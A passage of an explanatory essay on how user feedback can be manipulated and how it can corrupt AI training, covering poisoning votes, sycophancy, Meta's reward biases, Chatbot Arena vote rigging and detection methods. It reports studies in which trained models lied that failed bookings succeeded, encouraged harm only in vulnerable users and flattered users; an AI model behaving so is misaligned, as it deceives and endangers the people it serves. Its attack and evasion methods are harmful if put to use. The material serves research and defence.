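The attack was much weaker with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies. The false claim appeared in about 11 per cent of multiple-choice answers and 5 per cent of open-ended ones. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to the KTO result, but both figures are far below the 51 and 65 per cent seen with KTO. The DPO result is better evidence that the weakness isn't unique to KTO than that every method is equally exposed.

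One person could plausibly cast 200 votes, but the researchers didn't try to change a live product, and they point out that commercial systems may have protections they couldn't test. Meta, for instance, removes users' messages that closely resemble each other before choosing what to train on. This is meant to avoid redundancy, but it would probably also remove many of the votes in a repetitive attack.

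Like the coffee buyer's refusal, these votes are manipulation, because someone who votes for false financial news benefits only if the developer treats the vote as sincere.

### What users say in their next message

Users also react in words. Someone who writes "that's wrong, the meeting is on Tuesday" expresses the same disapproval as a thumbs down and also explains the mistake. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for such comments in two public collections of conversations. WildChat contains conversations that people shared in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models. LMSYS comes from a site where people compare chatbots, so it contains more odd questions and deliberate tests.

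The researchers read about a hundred conversations and marked each user message after the first as praise, one of four kinds of negative feedback, or no feedback. The negative kinds were rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, correcting it, and asking for missing information. More than half of users' later messages contained feedback. Most of it was negative, and praise was rare.

This is awkward for a developer who treats continuing a conversation as a good sign. If a user writes back within ten minutes to complain, Meta's signal would count the complaint in the reply's favour. People chatting with an AI character may continue for happier reasons than people trying to fix a spreadsheet, but a developer can't tell from the signal alone why a user continued.

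Praise can be misleading too. Liu and colleagues compared 1,000 messages that led to a praised reply with 1,000 random ones from each collection. The messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic. In the examples the researchers read, users tended to praise the model for answering inappropriate requests that it might have refused. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to "jailbreak" the model (get around its safety training) and used praise to encourage it to continue with harmful tasks.

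Someone who wants instructions for a scam and gets them may praise the model sincerely, and that praise shows what they prefer. They may also be praising it to get the next step. In either case, a developer who trains on the praise will teach the model to help with scams, even though the user may never have thought about future training.

The large-scale comparison relied on another AI model to find the feedback, and that model made many mistakes. In the researchers' own check, about 61 per cent of the messages the model marked as feedback were feedback, and it found only about 36 per cent of the actual feedback. The difference in toxicity was also small. The finding that some users praise harmful answers is therefore more reliable than any estimate of how many do.

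Liu and colleagues also tested whether feedback could improve a model. Using the content of complaints helped on short questions but not on longer, more complicated ones. They also found that simply promoting praised replies and suppressing criticised ones can make a model worse.

In September 2026, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argued in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the usual way of measuring improvement had made the feedback look worse than it was. They took good answers to 500 hard questions and introduced four kinds of error into each, such as reversing a condition in a piece of code. Then they asked two AI models to improve the damaged answers, with and without a simulated user's comment. They repeated the test on 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

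| Model and data | Problem fixed without feedback | Problem fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, introduced errors | 86% | 96% |
| Small model, introduced errors | 43% | 78% |
| Large model, real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Small model, real complaints | 26% | 53% |

The researchers then showed another AI model pairs of improved answers and asked it which was better. For real complaints that the large model had fixed only with the help of feedback, the judge chose the fixed answer 34 per cent of the time. Judges tended to miss errors that AI models also had trouble fixing without help. Earlier researchers who used such judges may therefore have concluded that feedback was useless because the judges missed the improvements.

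The evidence from real conversations is weaker than the table suggests. When the researchers checked by hand whether answers had fixed the problem, the agreement score was 0.81 for introduced errors but only 0.24 for real complaints, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. They also left out praise, and about half of the real complaints did not apply to other users. For example, someone might ask for a pasta recipe and then complain that it isn't vegan. The complaint is honest, but a model trained on it would give vegan recipes to everyone who asked for pasta.

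Corrections have an advantage over votes because they make claims that a developer can check, such as that the meeting was on Tuesday. But developers who leave the checking to an AI model may miss genuine corrections, and the same weakness could let false ones through. Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't test deliberately false corrections.

### Models that learn to manipulate users

So far the users have been influencing the model. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the opposite direction. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their tests. They had it talk to simulated users, picked the conversations with the best and worst reactions, trained it on these using KTO, and repeated the process. There were four kinds of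 conversation:

- In therapy-like talks, users wanted to do something harmful and reacted well to encouragement. The model learned to encourage them, even to use drugs or become violent.
- Users who wanted to book something reacted badly to news of an error. They couldn't see the booking system, and the model learned to tell them that failed bookings had succeeded.
- Some users weren't sure whether to take a harmful step, such as skipping a vital medicine. Those who took it felt good afterwards and gave better reactions, so the model learned to play down the risks.
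- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with the user, however extreme their views.

These behaviours appeared after only a few rounds of training. In the booking conversations, even a sensible user could react well to a lie because they couldn't know about the error. In the therapy-like conversations, it seems less realistic for every user to reward harmful encouragement. The researchers therefore repeated that experiment with only 2 per cent of users rewarding it, while the rest preferred good advice. They also gave the model notes about each user, describing some as gullible and others as independent.

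The model learned to encourage harm only among the 2 per cent of users who were vulnerable, and kept giving everyone else good advice. Suppose harmful encouragement gets a thumbs up from 2 users in 100 and a thumbs down from the other 98. Encouraging only those two raises the model's score, whereas encouraging everyone would lower it sharply. In further tests, where half of the users were vulnerable, the model could often tell the two groups apart by small differences in their first messages, although this was sometimes harder.

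Paid labellers give a model less opportunity for this kind of targeting, because it usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply. It can still learn tricks that work on most labellers, but it can't use them only on the gullible ones.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed in ordinary safety training, which did little to reduce the harm in the therapy-like talks, even when it made up three quarters of the data. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity, which made the model look safer than it was. Second, they had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task this stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk people out of booking instead. It told one user who wanted a film festival pass that reading so many subtitles could be tiring.

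The researchers simulated all of the users in these experiments and chose situations where they expected trouble, so the results can't establish how often commercial chatbots behave like this. But they do show that an average can hide harm to a small group. When 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same on the standard tests as it had before training.

### When the system changes what people want

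The simulated users reacted in fixed ways, which the model learned to exploit. A system may also be able to change what a person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this with a reward function that depends on θ, which here includes the person's beliefs and emotions as well as their preferences. The AI's actions can change θ, whereas in an assistance game it stays fixed.

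Their main example is Bob, whose feed could show him conspiracy theories. At first, Bob hates this and values each such recommendation at −100. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each one at 100. If we suppose that showing him nothing of the kind is always worth 0, then over ten recommendations there are two obvious ways to keep score:

| How the system scores its recommendations | Ten conspiracy theories | None |
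|---|---|---|
| By what Bob wants at the time | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 | 0 |
| By what Bob wanted at the start | 10 × −100 = −1,000 | 0 |

A recommendation system that maximises clicks over time is close to the first row, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. It does best by changing Bob, even though this causes one bad reaction. The second row seems to protect him only because he started out disliking conspiracy theories. If he had already believed in them when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing them to him forever. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in", and it could also prevent people from changing for the better.

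Having the system optimize only for the near future weakens its incentive to change Bob for later gains, but may encourage other kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change. They found that each one either allows influence that people would object to or is so cautious that the AI's best option is often to do nothing. They also point out that we can't tell from the numbers alone whether the influence is bad. If the feed offered running clubs instead, and Bob hated the first run but loved the rest, the numbers would be the same, but many people would be glad the system had persisted.

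The example shows a gap in the test for strategic behaviour. Bob passes the test because, by the tenth recommendation, he would click even if he were sure that no system was learning from him. But his clicks still aren't good evidence of what he would have wanted without the system's influence.

Bob might even have protected himself by acting strategically. If he had known what the feed would do to him, he could have refused to open the first conspiracy video despite his curiosity, like the listener who skips a guilty pleasure. The model leaves out this kind of self-defence because only the AI in it plans ahead.

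### OpenAI's sycophancy rollback

A similar problem appeared in April 2025 in ChatGPT, a product used by millions of people. An OpenAI update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes how the model uncritically praised almost any idea, including harmful ones. OpenAI withdrew the update after three days, according to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*.

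OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, OpenAI added that the update had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including the new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company said that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the problem worse.

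An extra reward signal can teach a model to flatter even if the signal is usually helpful. Suppose the main reward scores an honest reply 1 and a flattering one 0.6, while the extra signal, a prediction of whether the user will give a thumbs up, scores them 0.3 and 0.9. The main reward alone would favor the honest reply, but if both signals count equally, the honest reply averages 0.65 and the flattering one 0.75, so the model learns to flatter.

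OpenAI's pre-release tests didn't prevent this. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers said the model seemed slightly "off", but users in the A/B tests liked it, and the company released it. The A/B tests relied partly on the same kind of reaction as the new reward signal. If people tend to press thumbs up for flattery, that tendency helps both to produce a flattering model and to get it through the tests.

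This is OpenAI's own account, and the company said only that each change may have contributed, not how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to find out what had gone wrong, and its explanation fits both Williams and colleagues' experiments and what Meta found in its own data.

### Why Meta avoided training directly on users' reactions

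At first, the predicted reactions looked useful to Meta's team. The predictions for continuing and for thumbs up mostly agreed with the annotators' preferences about which versions were better. But Nie and colleagues concluded that it would be a mistake to train the model directly to maximise them, because of four biases:

- Users often didn't react to a clarifying question but pressed thumbs up for the final answer. A model trained on thumbs would therefore learn to give long answers instead of asking what the user meant.
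- Users tended to press thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when people and chatbots exchange thanks and compliments. The prediction model gave the compliments credit for the whole conversation.
- The balance of positive and negative reactions differed between activities, such as romantic role-play and making images. The prediction model could get good results by recognising the activity and ignoring the quality of the reply.
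- The prediction model paid too much attention to how happy the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

These biases can arise without any manipulation, and they show that users may give a thumbs up for reasons that have little to do with the reply. The biases also differ between products. Training on Meta's thumbs-up data would have discouraged useful questions, whereas Cursor's rewards encouraged needless ones.

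The team became more cautious after version 12 failed. Before releasing it, they used a reward model to compare its replies with those of the previous version. On conversations from real users, the reward model rated the new replies higher 70.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 65 per cent for successful versions. On internal test conversations, it rated them higher only 43.7 per cent of the time. After release, the share of users who engaged hardly changed, and those who did used the characters 2.9 per cent less. The new version also used far too many emojis. The team concluded that training had improved the reward model's scores instead of making the replies better for users, and decided to treat scores above 65 per cent as a warning.

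Since then, they have used the predicted reactions only in rejection sampling. The developer generates several replies to the same message, scores them and trains the model to imitate the highest-scoring one. This limits how far training can push the model toward high scores, because it can only imitate replies that existing models already produce. Rejection sampling doesn't remove the biases, since a flattering reply can still get the highest score.

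Meta still judges each version by how much people use it, because the team aims to increase engagement. Its best versions raised the amount of use by up to 19.4 per cent in week-long tests. Avoiding direct training on reactions protects the model from some errors in the data. But if people keep chatting and later regret it, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of moreish content, a successful A/B test won't reveal the problem.

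### Three explanations for one thumbs up

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a plan to leave their job and open a restaurant. The chatbot calls the plan brilliant and adds a table of likely costs, and the user presses thumbs up. The user may have found the table helpful, or they may have enjoyed the compliment. They may also sell restaurant franchises and have invented the plan to get the chatbot to encourage other people to open restaurants.

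The developer receives the same record in all three cases. Training on it makes sense in the first case, rewards flattery in the second and helps the franchise seller in the third. A seller who was sure that nobody would train on the vote wouldn't bother to press the button, but a user who enjoyed the compliment still might. The test for strategic behaviour can therefore identify manipulation, but it can't distinguish useful help from flattery. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI planned, can help distinguish useful help from flattery, but not from manipulation. A year later, the flattered user may regret having opened a restaurant, while the seller is still satisfied.

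Small groups are especially hard to interpret. In Hillel and colleagues' experiment, malicious votes that made up about 1 per cent of the data changed the model's answers about financial news. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement because they were vulnerable to it. If a developer found a similar cluster of votes for harmful replies, the votes could have come from attackers or from victims. Ignoring them would be sensible in both cases, but the developer should perhaps block the attackers' accounts, whereas the victims need help. General tests would probably have missed both groups, because average scores hardly changed in either experiment.

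The two directions can also reinforce each other. If the franchise seller and a few colleagues make the chatbot more enthusiastic about restaurants, it will compliment other users' plans more often, and some of those users will press thumbs up because they enjoy the compliments. These later votes are sincere, come from unconnected accounts and soon outnumber the sellers' votes, so a developer who checked the most recent data for manipulation would find mostly honest feedback.

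## How manipulation could be detected

A developer can't tell the franchise seller from a grateful user from the thumbs up alone. The developer could also look at the seller's other choices, what the seller does when nothing is at stake, how other people voted, or how the votes changed the model. Each kind of evidence exposes some manipulators but also makes some honest people look suspicious.

### Consistency tests

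GARP tests whether a set of choices fits any single utility function. It might catch people who act out false tastes, because they may contradict themselves. But in the research that uses GARP to find malicious agents, passing the test is the warning sign. *Afriat's Test for Detecting Malicious Agents* (Krishnamurthy and Hoiles, 2012) assumes that malicious agents maximise a utility function.

In an example from *Reinforcement Learning and Nonparametric Detection of Game-Theoretic Equilibrium Play in Social Networks* (2015), a social network sets up two fake accounts and tracks how many of each account's friends and followers a suspected spambot reaches. The network varies how strictly it checks for bots around each account, and this strictness serves as the price. A bot with a goal shifts its effort to wherever the checks are looser. Normal users in the model have no goal and act at random,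 so their choices over 20 rounds are usually inconsistent.

In simulations with three agents at a time, the test missed fewer than 5 per cent of malicious groups. It also wrongly flagged about 30 per cent of normal groups as malicious, even after the researchers adjusted the checks to reduce such errors.

Real people seldom act at random, so an honest fruit buyer with steady tastes would pass the test and come under suspicion. A developer who wants to learn people's preferences would do better to treat failure as the warning sign, but failures often have innocent causes. The same 2015 paper tested electricity use in ten zones of Ontario over 79 days. None passed individually, and only six did after allowing for a plausible amount of measurement error. Yet the data for all ten zones together fitted a model in which each zone responds to what the others do. Someone who buys whatever their friends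 are buying may look just as inconsistent when tested alone.

Passing a revealed preference test can also be very weak evidence of rational choice. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, compare a shopper who passes after ten purchases to a student who passes a ten-question exam by guessing every answer. They prove that enough purchases at randomly chosen prices will expose any given departure from rational choice. The number required depends on how sharply the shopper responds to prices, which an analyst may not know.

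More data doesn't help detect someone who fakes their preferences consistently. Suppose a buyer cares only about apples but always spends half their money on apples and half on pears. With 12 to spend, they buy three apples and six pears when apples cost 2 and pears cost 1, and six apples and three pears when the prices swap. At either set of prices, the other bundle would have cost 15, which is more than they had, so the two choices don't contradict each other. No other prices would produce a contradiction either, because someone whose utility is the number of apples multiplied by the number of pears would always make the same purchases. As Krishnamurthy explains, the test only requires that some utility function fit the purchases, so it doesn't have to be the buyer's own.

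This lie is expensive, because the buyer ends up with half the apples they could have had. Smaller lies can be very cheap. Suppose another buyer's true utility is

0.6 × ln(apples) + 0.4 × ln(pears).

A person who divides their money between apples and another fruit would, if honest, spend 60 per cent of it on apples. If they spend 50 per cent instead, they appear to value the two fruits equally, but they lose only as much utility as they would by giving up 2 per cent of their budget. Moderate changes near the person's best choice can therefore greatly alter what an observer infers while reducing the person's utility only slightly.

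Researchers have found something similar with radars that hide their goals from an adversary. *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) reports that a small deliberate loss of performance was enough to conceal most of a radar's strategy. An earlier paper, *How Can a Cognitive Radar Mask Its Cognition?* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2021), shows that more complete concealment requires a larger loss of performance. The adversary in both papers doesn't know that the radar is hiding anything, and one that did might be harder to fool.

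### Changing what people believe

A consistency test uses only people's choices to detect strategic behavior. A company can instead change people's reasons for being strategic and see whether they behave differently, as in the music player experiment.

The coffee shop could do this by promising 100 randomly chosen customers that their purchases won't affect next month's price, and comparing them with another 100 who get no promise. Suppose that in each group, 60 people value the box at 10 and 40 value it at 5. With the promise, all 60 high-value customers buy at 8. Without it, only 20 of them buy, and the other 40 refuse in the hope of getting a lower price, as in the equilibrium described earlier. The shop learns that about 40 in every 100 customers are hiding what the coffee is worth to them, but it can't tell which of the 80 people who refused in the second group are doing so.

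The method is much weaker when manipulation is rare. Suppose 1 per cent of users always give a thumbs up to replies that praise restaurants, while everyone else does so half the time. If the developer tells a random group that nobody will train on their votes, and the manipulators in that group start voting like everyone else, the group's share of thumbs up falls by only half a percentage point. The developer would need about 157,000 people in each group, each voting once, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If 20 per cent of users were manipulating, about 390 in each group would be enough. Random assignment is therefore best suited to finding widespread exaggeration, such as labellers who all slightly overstate their preference for their own side.

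A developer could try to test one labeller by alternating between comparisons that count and comparisons that don't, and announcing which is which. Suppose the labeller picks the friendlier reply in 95 per cent of the 50 comparisons that count and 73 per cent of the 50 that don't. Fewer than one in a hundred honest labellers would show a rise that large by chance. But the labeller has to believe the announcements, and may work out what the developer is looking for. Old habits can also hide the difference, as they did with the ultimatum game players who kept rejecting unfair offers after their training role had ended. The announcements should also be true, because people who catch a company lying about how it uses their data will have less reason to believe it next time.

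A clear difference between groups shows that people are being strategic, but they might be teaching the system rather than manipulating it. To find out, a music app could build one set of recommendations from what people did when they thought it was learning, and another from what they did when they thought it wasn't. If listeners prefer the first set, they were probably helping the app learn their tastes.

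### Comparing with words and with behaviour elsewhere

Behaviour that doesn't affect the system can be good evidence of one person's preferences. If the customer who refused to pay 8 for a box of coffee regularly buys the same box for 9 from a shop that charges everyone the same price, they almost certainly value it at more than 8. Purchases from before the first shop introduced personal prices would also be useful, although tastes and incomes change.

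But this evidence is usually in someone else's records, and it may come from a different situation. A person might pay 9 at a railway station because they are tired and have nowhere else to go, then honestly refuse to pay 8 at home.

Asking the person is easier, but the answer helps only if they have no reason to lie. A customer who refuses coffee to get a lower price will also say that it is worth little to them, so their words will match their behaviour. When words and behaviour conflict, the cause may be weakness of will, politeness or a mistake, as with the late-night scroller. A mismatch is a reason to ask the person what happened, but it is far from proof of manipulation.

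People may be more honest when an answer can't be held against them. In a survey technique called randomised response, each person tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, they answer "yes", and if it lands tails, they answer the question truthfully. Suppose a platform asks whether people have ever voted for an answer they knew to be false, and 55 per cent say yes. About 50 per cent would say yes because of the coin, and the other 5 per cent come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 10 per cent of users have done it. Because any yes could be due to the coin, it isn't a confession, and the platform can't identify the people responsible.

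### Comparing people with each other

A platform can get data on other users' behaviour more easily than records from another shop. It can look for people whose votes are very unusual, or for accounts whose votes are suspiciously alike.

Coordinated accounts are hard to identify by their matching answers because independent labellers sometimes give identical answers too. Suppose 1,000 labellers each make the same 20 comparisons between two replies, and each independently picks the more popular reply 80 per cent of the time. Two labellers then agree on any one comparison 68 per cent of the time, and the chance that they agree on all 20 is about 1 in 2,200. Since 1,000 labellers form 499,500 pairs, more than 200 pairs should match perfectly by chance. With 50 comparisons, even one perfect match by chance becomes very unlikely. But coordinated accounts can avoid perfect matches by disagreeing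 about replies they don't care about.

Peer prediction scores each person's reports against other people's, as the agreement bonus and the Bayesian truth serum do. Another version measures how often two labellers agree about the same pair of replies, then subtracts how often they would agree if their answers came from different pairs, so that they get no credit for agreement unrelated to the content. The figures below are invented. Each labeller picks the left-hand reply half the time unless the table says otherwise.

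| Labeller | Agreement on the same pair | Agreement on different pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, with typical tastes | 80% | 50% | 0.3 |
| Always picks the more flattering reply | 60% | 50% | 0.1 |
| Always picks the left-hand reply | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Honest, with the opposite tastes to most people | 20% | 50% | −0.3 |
| In a coordinated group, scored against other members | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

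The score is good at finding people who click without reading, but it is a poor test of honesty because it is lowest for the honest labeller with unusual tastes and highest for the conspirators. Scoring people only against labellers outside their group would fix the last row, but the developer would need to know who was in the group.

A labeller who manipulates only one topic is harder still to find. Suppose they behave like a typical honest labeller on 95 per cent of comparisons and give the opposite answer on the 5 per cent that concern restaurants. Their overall agreement falls from 80 to 77 per cent. Over 100 comparisons, chance alone often produces a larger difference between honest labellers. The developer would have to score each topic separately, and would have only five answers about restaurants to judge from.

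### Vote rigging on Chatbot Arena

The most detailed tests of these countermeasures concern Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor enters a prompt, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names and uses the vote to update a leaderboard based on the Bradley-Terry model. A high rank gives a model's developer valuable publicity. The votes in these studies affect a ranking rather than train a model, but they are the same kind of comparison that developers use in RLHF.

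To promote a model, a dishonest voter has to recognise it. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that asking "Who are you?" identified the model more than 90 per cent of the time for every model tested this way. But the site already discarded votes when a reply mentioned a model's name, so the researchers trained simple programs to recognise a model from the words it used. These programs were right more than 95 per cent of the time for most models.

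In simulations, moving the second-placed model to first took 696 dishonest votes, but the model came up so rarely that the attacker had to enter about 45,000 prompts to cast them. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes and 206,000 prompts. Because such attacks need so many prompts, limits on use are effective against them. If a site allowed each account 100 prompts a day, the smaller attack would take one account 450 days, or 450 accounts one day.

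Chatbot Arena already had such limits, along with bot protection and a system for detecting malicious users. After hearing from the researchers, its operators began adding logins and more checks that visitors were human. The operators said they knew of no real attempts to manipulate the ranking, but a successful attempt might have gone unnoticed.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, showed that an attacker can raise a model's ranking by voting even in comparisons that don't include it, because Bradley-Terry scores depend on one another. If the attacker's model has often beaten model X, a vote that raises X's score also raises the score of the attacker's model. In a simulation based on about 1.7 million past votes, 20,000 votes cast this way moved a model up about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted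 only in comparisons that included the model. These attackers always knew which models they were judging. In a more realistic test with 25 models and imperfect identification, the average gain was three or five places, depending on how much the attacker knew about past votes.

The researchers then tried three countermeasures. In one, they suspended anyone who gave the same answer 100 times in a row and discarded their next 200 votes, because an attacker who waits for a particular model abstains from about 99 per cent of votes. This removed 80 per cent of the attacker's gain, but an attacker can avoid suspension by answering at random while waiting.

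A statistical test measured how likely a normal user would be to cast a given user's votes. It caught those random answers and one of the two attacks that used every vote. When this attacker mixed in about 20 per cent normal votes, the detection rate fell to 20 per cent, but the attack lost less than 15 per cent of its effect. The other attack, which used only the public leaderboard, was hard to detect even without normal votes mixed in.

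Both of these methods assess users, so an attacker can weaken them by opening more accounts. If the attacker spreads 20,000 votes over 2,000 accounts, each account casts only ten, too few to show much of a pattern. So Min and colleagues also tried filtering individual votes, discarding those that went against a clear favourite. The attacks still gained six or seven places under the strictest version, which discarded votes against any model expected to win more than 70 per cent of the time, and nine or ten under the mildest, which set the limit at 90 per cent.

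The strict filter would also distort honest voting. Suppose one model really wins 75 per cent of its contests with another. The filter would discard the remaining 25 per cent of the votes, so the stronger model would appear to win every time. It would also be hard for a weaker model that had recently improved to rise, because the filter would discard votes that reflected the improvement.

Both studies used simulations, and a real attacker would face several protections at once. Still, the attacker who added normal votes gave up very little to evade the best of the tests applied to users.

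### Response times

How long a labeller takes to choose might be a further clue. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use a model from psychology in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold and then decides. A stronger preference makes the evidence build up faster, so the person answers sooner. They aim to estimate the average preference of a varied group, which can't be estimated reliably from choices alone. Response times made the estimates more accurate in tests on simulated data and on people's choices between smaller rewards sooner and larger ones later.

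Response times could help developers tell careful labellers from those with strong preferences. Suppose two labellers both pick the friendlier reply 95 per cent of the time. Friendliness is worth 2.9 on the Bradley-Terry scale to the first labeller, but only 1 to the second, who reads very carefully. In this model, the second labeller takes nearly nine times as long on average. To use this difference, a developer would need several answers from each labeller, because the method Echenique and colleagues propose assumes that everyone is equally careful.

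Response times are less useful against someone who is trying to mislead the developer. They can expose a script that always takes exactly four seconds, or a person who judges two long replies faster than anyone could read them. But a labeller who has decided in advance to pick the friendlier reply has nothing to weigh up, so they answer as quickly as someone with a strong, sincere preference. They can also wait a few seconds if quick answers attract attention.

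The method could even give manipulators more influence. Echenique and colleagues multiply each choice by a weight that depends on how long it took. For quick answers, the weight is roughly

threshold ÷ time − 1 ÷ threshold.

With a threshold of 1, an answer that takes 0.5 units of time has a weight of about 1, and one that takes 0.1 has a weight of about 9. A labeller who knew this could increase their influence ninefold by clicking five times as fast. A developer could ignore answers that take less than some minimum time, but manipulators would then take just longer than the minimum. Echenique and colleagues say that standard alignment datasets don't record response times yet. If developers start recording them, they would be wise to check for this problem before weighting votes by response time.

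### Tracing a change to its source

A developer can also start with something odd in the model's behaviour, such as a sudden tendency to promote restaurants, and look for the feedback that caused it. The most direct way is to retrain the model without one person's feedback and see what changes.

In the office heating example, the five colleagues set the temperature to 18, 19, 20, 21 and 32 degrees, and the average is 22. Without the person who chose 32, the average would be 19.5. Leaving out the person who chose 18 would raise it to 23. So the colleague who exaggerated had the most influence, moving the average by 2.5 degrees.

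Leaving out each person in turn would take 100,000 training runs for a language model with 100,000 users. If one user is responsible, the developer can instead leave out half the users, see whether the enthusiasm disappears, and keep halving the group that contains the cause. That takes about 17 runs, which is still a lot of computation for a large model. A method that needs less computation is to record how far each person's feedback pushes the model towards the behaviour during training, and add up these small effects. The result is an estimate, and may be wrong if pieces of feedback affect one another.

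Coordinated groups are harder to trace. If 100 accounts promote the same false claim, removing any one of them may hardly change the model. In the LLM Hypnosis study, for example, removing one of the 100 malicious examples about financial news would probably have had too small an effect to notice. The developer has to suspect that the accounts are coordinated before removing them as a group.

Tracing shows who influenced the model, but not whether they were honest. A colleague who really liked working at 32 degrees would have moved the average just as far. If a model began describing images in words, tracing might lead to the four blind labellers who wanted descriptions. It can also lead to the flattered users, who voted sincerely after the franchise sellers had voted. To find the sellers, the developer has to keep older versions of the model and identify when the change began.

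Developers can make tracing easier by changing one thing at a time, which OpenAI didn't do in its sycophantic update.

### Most people a test flags may be honest

A test that is usually right can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 1 per cent of a platform's 100,000 users are manipulating it, and a test catches 90 per cent of manipulators but wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest users. The test flags 900 of the 1,000 manipulators and 4,950 of the 99,000 honest users, so only about 15 per cent of the 5,850 people flagged are manipulators.

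The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the next table shows. Each row changes only what it describes.

| Situation | Manipulators flagged | Honest users flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| Only 0.5% of honest users are flagged | 900 | 495 | 65% |
| 10% of users are manipulating | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| Manipulators adapt, and the test catches 20% | 200 | 4,950 | 4% |
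| Two independent tests must both flag a user | 810 | about 250 | 77% |

Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few manipulators. Even if a test caught all 1,000 manipulators, they would make up only 17 per cent of the people it flagged. The test in the spambot experiment caught about 95 per cent of malicious groups and wrongly flagged about 30 per cent of normal ones. If those rates applied to individual users, only about 3 per cent of the people flagged would be manipulators.

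Requiring two tests to agree would probably help less than the figure of 77 per cent implies, because that figure holds only if the tests make unrelated mistakes. A parent who shares an account with two children may have inconsistent choices, unusual tastes and erratic response times, and could easily fail several tests at once.

A flag that is far too unreliable to justify an accusation may be good enough for cleaning training data. If the platform suspends everyone flagged in the original example, it suspends 4,950 honest people along with 900 manipulators. If it only leaves their votes out of training, manipulators fall from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent of the remaining users, and the developer loses only 5 per cent of the honest users' data.

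### Unusual users, privacy and adaptation

Even cleaning data is risky if false alarms are more common in one group than in others. Suppose 2,000 of the honest users write in a minority language, and the test flags half of them because their votes look unlike everyone else's. It flags 3,950 of the other 97,000, so the overall rate of false alarms is still 5 per cent. If the developer discards the votes of everyone flagged, the minority loses half of its votes, while other honest users lose about 4 per cent of theirs. The model then gets worse for people who already have little influence on it. A developer should therefore measure false alarms separately for each group, although this requires knowing which group each user belongs to.

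That is one example of a wider conflict between detection and privacy. To find coordinated accounts, a platform may want logins, device details and internet addresses. Comparing a person's behaviour with what they do elsewhere requires records from other companies, and tracing requires the platform to keep each person's feedback, possibly for years. People who protect their privacy are also likely to look suspicious, because private browsing may leave the same gaps in their records as hiding purchases behind a guest account.

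Random assignment and randomised response intrude much less on users' privacy, because they estimate how common manipulation is without identifying anyone. A platform could start with these and collect more personal information only if the problem is large. But it could then miss rare, concentrated attacks, which are too small to show up in group averages.

Manipulators can also learn how a test works. An attacker with several accounts can vote differently from each one, see which the platform suspends, and copy the behaviour of the rest. If the platform quietly ignores suspicious votes instead, the attacker learns much less, but honest users who are wrongly flagged don't know that their votes have stopped counting and can't appeal. As a compromise, the platform could delay suspensions and apply them to many accounts at once. Attackers would then find it harder to work out which behaviour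 was detected, while honest users would still know they had been suspended and could appeal.

A test that attackers know how to beat can still limit what they do. To stay hidden, they have to cast some normal votes, leave time between clicks, or spend money on fruit they don't want. The protection this provides depends on how much attackers must give up to look normal. On Chatbot Arena, looking normal reduced the attack's effect by less than 15 per cent, which would hardly discourage a company that wanted a better ranking.
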